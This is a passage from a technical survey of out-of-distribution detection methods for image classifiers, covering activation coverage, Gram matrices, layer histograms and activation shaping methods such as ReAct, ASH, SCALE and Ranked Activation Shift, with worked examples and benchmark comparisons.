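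Real activations vary continuously, so even the first case is less clear-cut. If some training images activate both neurons weakly, the first neuron's product could be 0.462 for those images too, and the bin would no longer be empty. A later layer could still detect the new input if it had a neuron that responds to the difference between the two activations. That neuron would normally stay off, so the new input would put it in an unusual state. But training does not specifically encourage such a neuron to develop.

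The tie in the second row is an extreme case of a wider weakness. Whenever the softmax is close to uniform, every neuron's state is close to 0.5, however strange its activation. A ReLU neuron that is off has a state of exactly 0.5, so for neurons that are often off in training, the bin at 0.5 is full. NAC-UE can therefore give high coverage to an input with a nearly uniform softmax, which MSP would flag. The weakness matters less for channels that are at least slightly active in nearly every training image, because few of their training states are near 0.5.

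### Coverage and the classifier's mistakes

NAC is based on a premise from software testing that rare states lead to mistakes, so low coverage should accompany mistakes on familiar data too. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) tested this for regression, where a network predicts a number rather than a class.

A regression network has no softmax, so the regression version of the method replaces the KL divergence with the Mahalanobis distance between the network's prediction and the mean prediction on ID data. The rest of the method is the same. The experiments used small networks with 128 neurons per hidden layer, trained on ten standard datasets, and OOD inputs made by shifting the original inputs by about four standard deviations.

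Franke and colleagues compared NAC with two common ways of estimating uncertainty. One trains ten networks and measures how much their predictions differ. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network ten times while randomly switching off some of its neurons. On six of the ten datasets, NAC's uncertainty had the highest correlation with whether an input was ID or OOD. The researchers had tuned NAC on other inputs shifted in the same way, which probably helped it.

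On ordinary test data, however, NAC's uncertainty had the lowest correlation of the three with the squared prediction error on seven of the ten datasets. Franke and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the score responds to unfamiliar inputs without reacting to other sources of error. The result also weakens the argument from software testing, because rare states in these networks indicated unfamiliar inputs but had little to do with the size of the errors on familiar ones.

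Liu and colleagues report that NAC-UE is a better-calibrated measure of confidence than MSP, meaning that its values more closely match how often the classifier is right. For CIFAR-10 test images mixed with CIFAR-100 images, the calibration error was 50.62 with MSP and 33.04 with NAC-UE. But the classifier is always wrong on the CIFAR-100 images, so a score that only recognises them as OOD will reduce the error. The test therefore doesn't show that coverage can find mistakes among the CIFAR-10 images.

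### Ranking models by coverage

Coverage can also be used to compare models. NAC-ME (ME stands for model evaluation) averages each neuron's coverage over all possible states, then averages over neurons. The neuron in the worked example above, with coverages of 0.4, 1, 1, 1 and 0 in five equal bins, would score 0.68. Liu and colleagues expect a network whose training data fills more of the activation space to cope better with covariate shift, such as sketches of objects it has seen only in photographs and paintings. They scored successive checkpoints from the same training run and compared the ranking with accuracy on images in an unfamiliar style or setting. Averaged over four collections of datasets, the rank correlation for a ResNet-18 was about 62%, compared with 57% for ranking by validation accuracy. Across four networks, the gain in rank correlation ranged from about 1 to 12 points,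 but the checkpoints that NAC-ME selected were only 0.2 to 1.1 points more accurate on average. The measure needs no OOD images, so it is useful as a tie-breaker between checkpoints, but the gains are too small to establish that filling the activation space makes a network robust.

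## Scores that summarise the activations of a whole layer or channel

Another group of detectors reduces a channel or a whole layer to summary statistics, such as averages, peaks or products of channels, and then checks whether these are typical. Products capture some of the combinations of neurons that usually fire together, which separate histograms for each neuron can't show. A histogram pooled over a layer doesn't even record which neuron produced each activation.

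### Gram matrices

A Gram matrix measures how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same places in an image. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, use it to check whether a network's activations are consistent with the class it predicts. If the network labels an image "dog", the image's Gram matrices should resemble those of training images it also labelled "dog".

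If channel i has the activation Fᵢ(m) at position m, and the grid has M positions, the entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Fᵢ(1)·Fⱼ(1) + … + Fᵢ(M)·Fⱼ(M).

Suppose two channels have the activations (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) at three positions. Their entry is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. If the second channel's activations were (3, 0, 1), its mean and maximum would stay the same, but the entry would be 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, because both channels would peak at the same position.

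Sastry and Oore also compute entries at higher orders p, raising every activation to the power p before multiplying and taking the p-th root of the sum. This reduces the effect of many small activations. At order one, a hundred positions where both channels have an activation of 0.1 give an entry of 1, the same as a single position where both have an activation of 1. At order two, the hundred positions give only 0.1, while the single position still gives 1.

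The detector works as follows:

1. Compute the matrices of every training image, for every layer and for orders 1 to 10.
2. For each predicted class, store the minimum and maximum of every entry.
3. For a new image, compare each entry v with the range for the predicted class. The deviation is 0 inside the range, (v − max)/|max| above it and (min − v)/|min| below it.
4. Add up the deviations in each layer, divide by that layer's average on ID validation images, and sum over layers. A higher total means a less familiar image.

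With a training range of 0 to 2, the entry of 7 has a deviation of (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5.

For ten classes and one layer of 512 channels, storing the ranges requires about 26 million numbers. Sastry and Oore therefore store the range of each row's sum instead, which requires about 102,000 numbers and changed their results by less than half a percentage point.

The products can reveal an unusual combination of active neurons, such as the one produced by input Q in the earlier four-neuron example, which turned on all four neurons at once and passed the range monitor. If we treat each neuron as a channel with one position, the first neuron's row sum for Q is 2.5 × (2.5 + 2 + 0.8 + 1.5) = 17, well above the training maximum of 10.5. It is harder to detect an input that activates only one of two neurons that always fire together in training, because their product is then 0, the same as when both are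 off.

Sastry and Oore tested the detector on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, without using any OOD images for tuning. The AUROC was 99.5% on SVHN house numbers, compared with 89.9% for MSP. On CIFAR-100 it was 79.0%, below MSP's 86.4%, and they acknowledge that the method does not perform well on near-OOD images. Its near-OOD performance is probably poor because Gram matrices mainly describe texture and style, which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share. In their tests, early layers contributed most to detection.

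The pairs of channels may matter less than the method's design suggests. Sastry and Oore repeated the test using only the diagonal of each matrix, where every channel is multiplied by itself. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, this version rejected 95.4% of OOD images on average, compared with 95.7% for the full matrix. (Both averages leave out the tests that pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.)

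Zhang and colleagues obtained much lower figures when they ran the detector on OpenOOD v1.5. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, its AUROC was 58.66% on near-OOD data and 71.73% on far-OOD data, while MSP reached 88.03% and 90.73%. Different test sets may explain part of the drop from Sastry and Oore's figures. Sastry and Oore's main results include tests on resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Zhang and colleagues exclude both because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

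The test sets probably don't account for the whole difference. OpenOOD's near-OOD figure is the average of the scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so if the detector had again scored 79.0% on CIFAR-100, it would have had to score 38.3% on Tiny ImageNet, which is below chance. OpenOOD also used a different network, a ResNet-18, but it is unclear how much this matters.

### Shifts in channel means

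Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a simpler statistic, the average activation of each channel. For a single image x, the discrepancy of channel c is

NMD_c(x) = (mean of channel c over all positions in x) − (mean of channel c over all positions and training images).

If three channels have training means of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and a new image produces 0.9, 1.1 and 0.3, the discrepancies are 0.4, −0.1 and 0. The detector collects these discrepancies from all layers in one vector, so it still records which channel shifted and in which direction.

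The method needs to store only one mean per channel. Many networks already contain these means because their batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, keep a running average of its activation during training. Dong and colleagues use that average directly, without another pass over the training data.

When Dong and colleagues scored four images from the same dataset together, the average size of the discrepancies separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.9%. To judge single images, they trained a small second classifier on discrepancy vectors from ID and OOD images. This classifier learns which channels matter and, if it has hidden layers, which combinations of shifts suggest an OOD image.

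With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, this reached an AUROC of 95.4%, but the second classifier had been trained on CIFAR-100 images. When Dong and colleagues replaced these with CIFAR-10 images cut into 16 shuffled blocks, the AUROC fell to 90.1%, still above the energy score's 87.1% on the same network. The 90.1% result is the fairer comparison with detectors that never see OOD images.

Which layers were useful also depended on the kind of OOD data. The first five layers were enough for the best result on SVHN, but detection on CIFAR-100 kept improving as Dong and colleagues added deeper layers.

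### Peaks within a channel

A channel's mean doesn't show whether the channel responded strongly in one place or weakly everywhere. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, argue that this difference helps to identify OOD images. A channel that has learned to detect a pattern should respond strongly at a few positions when the pattern is present, while an unfamiliar image may cause only weak, scattered activity. (They abbreviate the name to NAP, but the method is unrelated to Olber and colleagues' neuron activation patterns.)

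The Neural Activation Prior score uses the last convolutional features, before global pooling averages each channel into a single number. For C channels, it is

S(x) = (1/C) · Σ_c [max_c / (mean_c + ε)]²,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A channel with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 1 and contributes about 4² = 16. A channel with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same mean but contributes about 1. The detector stores no training statistics at all.

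The ratio does not depend on the overall strength of the activations, so (0.04, 0, 0, 0) also contributes about 16 if ε is negligible, although the channel has barely responded. Wan and colleagues combine the score with the energy score, which does depend on strength, as (energy score)ʷ · S¹⁻ʷ. They report that such combinations reduced FPR95 from 15.05% to 7.79% on CIFAR-10, from 41.40% to 25.71% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.66% to 29.86% on ImageNet.

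To choose the weight w, they use blurred and otherwise corrupted ID images in place of OOD images. This requires no real OOD data, but it also favours values of w that make the detector reject covariate-shifted images, which count as ID in OpenOOD.

Several methods from 2026 also use information that average pooling removes:

- *DAVIS* (2026) replaces each channel's mean with its maximum, or adds the standard deviation to the mean. It reports that all three statistics are higher for ID images in most channels, which suggests that dividing by the mean, as the Neural Activation Prior does, discards some useful evidence.
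- *Catalyst* (2026) computes a scaling factor for existing detectors from each channel's mean, standard deviation, maximum and entropy.
- *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses channel maxima, minima and activation fractions. In a two-dimensional plot, these statistics grouped CIFAR-10 images by class, although that alone doesn't show that OOD images fall outside the groups.
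- *COMBOOD* (2026) keeps only one maximum and one minimum for each activation layer, and combines them with penultimate-layer features.

### Histograms pooled over a layer

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2023), in *HAct*, describe a layer by a histogram of the products

Aᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ|,

where xⱼ is the layer's j-th input and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to output i. In the final layer, Aᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's contribution to the logit of class i. The histogram pools all the products and leaves out those below a small cut-off ε, since ReLU layers produce many zeros.

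HAct stores an average histogram for each class and layer. It compares a new image's histogram with the one for the predicted class using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to match the other. If the class average is (0.5, 0.5) over two bins of width 1 and the image has (0.75, 0.25), a quarter of the total has to move by one bin, so the distance is 0.25. HAct flags the image if the distance exceeds the threshold in any layer.

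On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report an average FPR95 of 0.03% over four OOD datasets, compared with 20.70% for the next best method. They chose ε using the same datasets. For the ResNet's convolutional layer, all three positive values they tried gave 0.03%, but ε = 0 gave 23.26%. On a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, FPR95 ranged from 0.08% to more than 30% depending on the cut-offs and sampling rates for the convolutional layers.

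The ImageNet result needs confirmation under a stricter protocol. The first version of the NAC paper reported the same figure, but the published version reported a much higher one. HAct's own results were weaker when the OOD images came from the same collection as the ID images. Its best FPR95 was 24% with a small network trained on eight CIFAR-10 classes, using the other two, deer and ships, as OOD images.

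Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, pool the penultimate activations themselves. They observed that ID images of different classes produce similar histograms, with most activations either close to zero or in a second, higher group. Their detector therefore needs only one average histogram for the whole training set. If p is the new image's smoothed histogram and q is the training average, the divergence adds up the KL divergences in both directions:

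D(p, q) = Σ_k (p_k − q_k) · log(p_k / q_k).

For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), this is 0.058 + 0.220 + 0 = 0.28.

WeiPer computes a second divergence from extra logits. It makes many copies of each class's weight vector in the final layer, adds random noise to each copy, and multiplies the features by the results. With ten classes and 100 copies, this gives 1,000 values for another pooled histogram. The final familiarity score is

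S(x) = −D(features) − λ₁ · D(extra logits) + λ₂ · MSP_W,

where MSP_W is the average maximum softmax probability over the noisy copies, and λ₁ and λ₂ are tuned weights. The detector has to store the two average histograms and the noisy weight vectors.

The table shows how much the histograms add, using AUROC on OpenOOD's ResNets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
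|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP_W only | 89.00% | 81.32% | 79.95% | 77.68% | 89.33% |
| Both divergences only | 90.53% | 76.68% | 68.95% | – | – |
| Full score | 90.54% | 81.37% | 79.01% | 80.05% | 95.54% |

Granz and colleagues' main result is an AUROC of 80.05% on near-OOD ImageNet data, almost two points above the strongest competitor in their comparison. The histograms clearly help there, but on CIFAR-100 they add almost nothing to MSP_W for near-OOD images and slightly reduce the AUROC for far-OOD ones. The full score also did poorly on an ImageNet transformer, with a near-OOD AUROC of 75.00% against 80.09% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Granz and colleagues suggest that the histogram is noisier for this network because it has too few penultimate features for its 1,000 classes.

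### What each representation keeps

Suppose four features respond to whiskers, wheels, fur and windows. Training images of cats produce (3, 0, 2, 0), and training images of trucks produce (0, 2, 0, 3). A new image with whiskers and wheels but no fur produces (3, 2, 0, 0). All three vectors contain one 3, one 2 and two 0s, so their pooled histograms are identical and the divergence is zero.

WeiPer's extra logits can reveal some of these permutations, because the class weights differ from feature to feature. If the cat logit is the sum of the whisker and fur activations, and the truck logit is the sum of the wheel and window activations, the training cat has a cat logit of 5 and a truck logit of 0, while the new image has 3 and 2.

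Another solution is to keep each feature in a fixed position. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) stores the average activation of each feature for each class. It reports that misclassified OOD images activate the main features of their predicted class more weakly than ID images do. Its score measures how far an image's whole activation profile is from the class average. *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms* (2025) keeps a separate histogram for each input dimension of a layer in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection.

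The table shows whether three new inputs would count as familiar under each of three basic representations. The per-neuron densities use raw activations and bins narrow enough to separate 2 from 3.

| Representation | Neuron identity | Exact value | Joint firing | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 3, 0) | (9, 0, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns | Kept | Lost, except on or off | Kept | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Familiar |
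| Per-neuron densities | Kept | Kept to within a bin | Lost | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| Pooled histogram | Lost | Kept to within a bin | Only how many neurons have each value | Familiar | Familiar | Unfamiliar |

NAC's influence weighting recovers a little of the information about how neurons fire together that per-neuron densities lose. A pooled histogram, by contrast, accepts a new combination of familiar features as long as the overall mix of strong and weak activations stays the same. This avoids false alarms on unusual ID images but also lets through OOD images built from the same features.

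## Clipping, pruning and scaling activations before scoring

Activation shaping edits an image's penultimate-layer activations, passes the edited vector through the final linear classifier and computes an ordinary score, usually energy, from the new logits. Clipping lowers the largest activations, pruning sets the smallest ones to zero, and scaling multiplies activations by a factor that depends on the image.

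### Clipping the largest activations

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) compared the average activations of the penultimate-layer neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet images, the averages were nearly the same for every neuron. On iNaturalist images, they varied much more across neurons, and some were very high. A few very active neurons can produce a large logit, and therefore a high energy score, for an image that shows none of the classes.

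ReAct (short for rectified activations) replaces every activation h with min(h, c). The limit c is the same for all neurons and is set from ID data, usually at the 90th percentile of the activations. Suppose a class has weights 2, 1 and 0.5 for three features, and c is 1. An OOD image with activations (5, 0.8, 0.6) has a logit of 11.1 for this class, far above the 3.75 of an ID image with activations (1.2, 0.9, 0.9). After clipping, the OOD image's logit is 3.1, below the ID image's new logit of 3.35.

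Early range monitors and ReAct both take upper limits on activations from training data. The monitors gave a warning when a neuron exceeded its limit. ReAct instead clips the excess, so that it no longer adds to the classifier's confidence, and then scores the input using the clipped activations.

The table shows how the percentile affects detection and accuracy on ImageNet. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scene photographs, Places and SUN.

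| Percentile | Limit c | AUROC | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 86.17% | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 90.45% | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 92.39% | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 92.95% | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 89.54% | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.14% | 74.62% | 67.14% |

Clipping too much also removes useful evidence from in-distribution inputs, and at the 65th percentile the detector performs worse than the energy score without clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they didn't need real OOD images for tuning.

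At the best setting, clipping lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss by using the clipped activations only for detection and classifying accepted images with the original ones. This requires a second pass through the final layer, which takes little compute. The accuracy losses of shaping methods therefore matter mainly to systems that use one set of logits for both tasks.

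ReAct helps most when OOD images produce the high activations it clips. It reduced FPR95 from 55.72% to 20.38% on iNaturalist, but only from 53.72% to 47.30% on Textures.

### Pruning and scaling: ASH and SCALE

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took almost the opposite approach. Their method, ASH, sets the smallest p percent of an image's activations to zero and treats the survivors in one of three ways:

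- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, the sum of the original activations divided by the number of survivors.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of the survivors.

SCALE, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, derived from ASH-S, uses the same factor but prunes nothing. With Q for the sum of all activations and Q_p for the sum of those above the image's own p-th percentile, it multiplies every activation by

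exp(r), where r = Q / Q_p.

The activation vectors (4, 3, 1, 1, 1) and (2.4, 2.2, 2, 1.8, 1.6) both add up to 10. Setting p = 60 keeps the top two activations in each. In the peaked vector these add up to 7, so r is 10/7, or about 1.43, and the factor is about 4.2. In the flatter vector they add up to 4.6, so r is about 2.17 and the factor is about 8.8.

| Rule | Peaked vector becomes | Sum | Flat vector becomes | Sum |
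|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 1, 1, 1) | 10 | (2.4, 2.2, 2, 1.8, 1.6) | 10 |
| ReAct, c = 2 | (2, 2, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | (2, 2, 2, 1.8, 1.6) | 9.4 |
| ASH-P | (4, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 7 | (2.4, 2.2, 0, 0, 0) | 4.6 |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| ASH-S | (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0, 0) | 29.2 | (21.1, 19.3, 0, 0, 0) | 40.4 |
| SCALE | (16.7, 12.5, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2) | 41.7 | (21.1, 19.3, 17.6, 15.8, 14.1) | 87.9 |

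If a class has a weight of 1 for every feature and no bias, these sums are its logits. ReAct and SCALE both favour the flat vector, although one lowers peaks and the other raises everything. ASH-P favours the peaked vector. ASH-S combines pruning with scaling, so its preference for the flat vector is weaker than SCALE's. ASH-B makes the two vectors identical. (Guglielmo and Masana describe ASH-B as using the average of the survivors, which would give 3.5 for the peaked vector and 2.3 for the flat one.)

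ASH and SCALE compute everything from the image and need no training data, but researchers still have to choose p, usually with OOD validation images. The best values are high. On ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues used p = 65 for ASH-B and p = 90 for ASH-S, which discards 90% of activations.

On the same ResNet-50 and four OOD sets as in the ReAct table, ASH-P had an AUROC of 89.04%, ASH-B 95.06% and ASH-S 95.12%. Djurisic and colleagues argue that large networks produce more detailed representations than classification needs, so simplifying them reduces accuracy only slightly. This argument doesn't explain why simplification helps detect OOD images, and Djurisic and colleagues asked other researchers for an explanation.

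Pruning can change the predicted class, since a class may score highest because of many small activations. SCALE multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which Xu and colleagues say leaves the prediction unchanged. This holds only if the final layer has no biases. With biases, scaling can change the prediction, but only when two classes are nearly tied. Suppose two classes have weighted sums of 2.0 and 1.9 and biases of 0 and 0.2. The second class wins by 2.1 to 2.0, but after scaling by 4 the first wins by 8.0 to 7.8.

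### Editing weights: DICE and LINe

DICE edits the final layer's weights instead of the activations. It uses training data to estimate how much each weight typically contributes to the logits, keeps the weights that contribute most and sets the rest to zero. DICE applies the same edit to every image, whereas ASH selects activations separately for each image.

LINe combines clipping with pruning. It uses training data to estimate each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much an outcome changes on average when one contributor joins the others. It then masks neurons that matter little for the predicted class.

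| Method | Data needed before use, apart from tuning | Can editing change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | ID activations, no labels | Yes |
| ASH | None | Yes |
| SCALE | None | Only through the biases |
| DICE | Training data | Yes |
| LINe | Training data | Yes |

On the four older ImageNet test sets, DICE had an AUROC of 90.77%, or 93.40% when combined with ReAct. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) lists LINe at 95.03%, almost level with ASH-S. DICE does less well under the OpenOOD protocol, where Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 83.80% on ImageNet, slightly below the 84.03% for the energy score on the unedited network.

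### Why scaling might work

Xu and colleagues explain SCALE by treating the activations within an image as draws from a Gaussian distribution with its negative values set to zero. ID and OOD images have different means μ and standard deviations σ. Their proposition is that if

μ_ID / σ_ID > μ_OOD / σ_OOD,

then there is a range of percentiles p for which the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total in ID images than in OOD images:

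Q_p / Q for ID < Q_p / Q for OOD.

Since r is the inverse of this share, ID images then get the larger factor.

The reasoning is easier to follow without the rectification. Write p as a fraction. The values of a Gaussian above its p-th percentile have an average of μ + C(p)·σ, where C(p) depends only on p. These values are a fraction 1 − p of the total number, so their share of the sum is

Q_p / Q = (1 − p) · (1 + C(p) · σ/μ).

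A higher ratio of mean to spread makes the share smaller. With p = 0.85, C(p) is about 1.55. If the mean of the ID activations is three times their standard deviation, the share is 0.228, r is 4.39, and the factor is about 81. If the mean of the OOD activations is twice their standard deviation, the share is 0.267, r is 3.75, and the factor is about 43.

Pruning instead brings the ID and OOD images' scores closer together in this model, because it removes 77% of the total activation from the ID image and 73% from the OOD image. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, raising p to 0.85 improved AUROC for scaling alone and lowered it for pruning alone, with ASH in between.

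In the ReAct paper, Sun and colleagues also modelled activations as rectified Gaussians, and showed that clipping lowers the average more when activations are more variable and skewed towards high values. Larger variation also lowers the ratio of mean to spread, so both methods penalise an image whose activation is concentrated in a few neurons.

Other results count against the claim that pruning hurts. ASH-P raised AUROC from 86.17% to 89.04% in Djurisic and colleagues' ImageNet tests, and from 84.03% to 85.44% in Guglielmo and Masana's. One possible reason is that the theory is based on total activation, while a logit weights each activation differently. Small activations may add noise to the logits that isn't captured by the total.

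The Gaussian assumption also has weak support. Xu and colleagues tested it image by image and found average p-values between 0.083 and 0.296. They took values above 0.05 as confirmation, but this only means that the test did not reject the assumption. The model also gives every neuron the same mean and spread.

### Where the condition fails

Guglielmo and Masana tested the condition on the ratio of mean to spread in the four main OpenOOD setups, all of which have rectified penultimate activations, and found that three violate it. The exception is probably ImageNet with its ResNet-50, where the strongest activations are higher for OOD images than for ID images, as SCALE requires. In the other three setups, which all use a ResNet-18, they are lower for OOD images.

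On CIFAR-10, OOD images also have higher weak activations than ID images, so their activation vectors are flatter. SCALE therefore amplifies OOD images more than ID images, which is the opposite of its intended effect. The table gives the average AUROC over the near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, using tuned percentiles.

| Setup | Energy, no shaping | ASH-P (pruning only) | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
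| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% | 85.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.34% | 81.29% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.02% | 90.29% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 85.44% | 90.42% |

The theory correctly predicts that scaling fails on CIFAR-10, but its predictions are poor for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that pruning is more discriminative than scaling for a broad range of percentiles in the setups that violate the condition. In their results, however, SCALE beats both pruning and plain energy in two of these three setups. The tuned percentiles may lie outside that range, or the logits may make up for a poor scaling factor. Violating the condition is a useful warning sign, but it does not mean that scaling will fail.

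The CIFAR-10 result also conflicts with earlier work. Djurisic and colleagues reported that ASH-S raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.57% to 96.61%, using a DenseNet and six mostly easy OOD sets. Guglielmo and Masana found that it lowered AUROC from 90.00% to 82.90% with OpenOOD's ResNet-18. The two studies used different networks and test sets, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more, but Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the shape of the activations depends more on the network than on the dataset.

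### Negative activations

SCALE's ratio r has a clear meaning only if no activation is negative. In that case Q_p can't exceed Q, so r is at least 1. Many newer networks have no ReLU before the final layer. Some use smoother functions that can output small negative values, while transformers usually end with a normalisation step that centres the activations around zero. Guglielmo and Masana list ten leading ImageNet classifiers, eight of which have penultimate activations that can be negative.

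Positive and negative values cancel in Q. The three vectors in the next table have the same five magnitudes and differ only in sign. SCALE keeps the two highest values.

| Activations | Q | Q_p | r | Factor exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 15 | 9 | 1.67 | 5.29 |
| (−5, 4, 3, −2, 1) | 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| (−5, 4, 3, −2, −1) | −1 | 7 | −0.14 | 0.87 |

The factor no longer measures how concentrated the activation is, and in the last row it shrinks the vector. If each image's activations sum to nearly zero, r is always close to zero and scaling does almost nothing except add noise.

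Guglielmo and Masana's results show how large the effect is. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts an image into patches.

| Method | ResNet-50 (rectified) | ViT-B/16 (unrectified) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, no shaping | 84.03% | 72.35% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 79.12% |
| ASH-P | 85.44% | 22.32% |
| ASH-S | 89.68% | 22.68% |
| SCALE | 90.42% | 68.64% |

SCALE drops from the best AUROC in the table to below plain energy. ASH does far worse, with an AUROC so far below 50% that reversing its ranking would give a fairly good detector. The scaling ratio can't be the reason, because ASH-P doesn't use one and does just as badly. (Guglielmo and Masana nevertheless mark ASH-P as applicable to transformers.) Pruning is the more likely cause, because it removes strongly negative activations along with those near zero. The lowest activations in a ReLU network carry little information, but in a transformer a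 value of −3 can matter as much as one of 3.

ReAct also ignores negative activations, since it has only an upper limit, but it leaves them in place and still improves on energy.

### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana's alternative, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), avoids both the ratio and the percentile. It gives every image the same set of activation values and keeps only their order:

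1. Sort the penultimate activations of each image in a set of ID images.
2. Average the largest values over all images, then the second-largest, and so on. The result is a reference profile.
3. For a new image, replace its largest activation with the largest value in the profile, its second-largest with the second value, and so on.
4. Compute the logits and the energy score.

If two ID images have activations (5, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 4, 1), their sorted values are (5, 2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 1, 0), which average to the profile (4.5, 2.5, 1, 0). Each activation of a new image is then replaced by the profile value of the same rank, so (0.5, 9, 0, 1) becomes (1, 4.5, 0, 2.5). The procedure works the same way for positive and negative activations.

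RAS needs only a small sample of ID images and no labels. It has no setting to tune, adds 6% to the running time and barely lowers accuracy, from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ResNet-50. Its AUROC was 86.55% on the ResNet-50, almost four points below SCALE, and 81.48% on ViT-B/16, nearly 13 points above SCALE. Using a separate profile for each class did not improve RAS.

The replacement discards all information about how strongly an image activates the network. An image with activations of (0.005, 0.09, 0, 0.01) would get the same edited vector as the one above, even though it barely activates the network. This can hurt detection. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, RAS raised the average energy score of MNIST digits from 5.37 to 6.39 and that of SVHN house numbers from 5.81 to 6.81. AUROC fell by about two points on MNIST and three on SVHN.

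Elsewhere, RAS helps by making scores less variable. On ImageNet, it changed the average energy score from 17.16 to 16.94 for ID images and from 12.31 to 12.55 for OOD images. This narrowed the gap between the averages, but the standard deviation also fell, from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images, so the two groups overlapped less.

Guglielmo and Masana also tested lowering and raising activations separately. On ImageNet, the average AUROC rose by 2.01 points when they only lowered activations above the profile, by 2.17 when they only raised those below it, and by 2.86 when they did both. The explanation behind ReAct, that OOD images have excessive activations, can account for the gain from lowering activations but not the gain from raising them.

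### AdaSCALE: a different percentile for each image

SCALE uses the same percentile for every image. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) adjusts the percentile according to how stable the image's activations are. This is based on the observation that, in ResNet-50, slight changes to an image shift the strongest activations more for OOD images than for ID ones.

AdaSCALE works as follows:

1. Change 5% of the image's pixel values slightly, choosing those with the least influence on the prediction.
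2. Run the changed image through the network, and add up how much the strongest 1% of the original activations have moved.
3. Multiply this sum by 10 and add a correction, the total of the changed image's activations at the positions of the original's strongest 5%, with negative values set to zero.
4. Find the fraction F of ID validation images whose result is no higher.
5. Set the percentile to p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min), and scale the activations as in SCALE.

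With p_min = 60 and p_max = 90, an unstable image with F = 0.9 gets p = 63 and a stable one with F = 0.1 gets p = 87. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in the denominator of r, which makes the factor larger. For the vector (4, 3, 1, 1, 1), keeping three activations gives a factor of 3.5, while keeping one gives 12.2.

The correction in the third step tends to be higher for ID images, so it counteracts the shift. Regmi includes it to stop an unreliable estimate of instability from overwhelming the logits. The correction raised average far-OOD AUROC across eight ImageNet networks from 89.18% to 92.73%.

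The method worked almost as well with ten ID validation images as with 5,000. It took 2.9 times as long as SCALE when it used gradients to choose the pixels and 1.6 times as long when it chose them at random. Random choice worked about as well as using gradients.

Independent tests disagree about AdaSCALE's improvement over SCALE. On a ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 91.62% for the version of AdaSCALE that scales activations and 90.42% for SCALE. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found 88.85% and 90.24%, respectively. On ViT-B/16, the two groups report 82.43% and 78.62% for AdaSCALE, though both put it well above SCALE. Differences in tuning could easily explain these gaps.

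### Activation Subspaces: shaping only what the classifier uses

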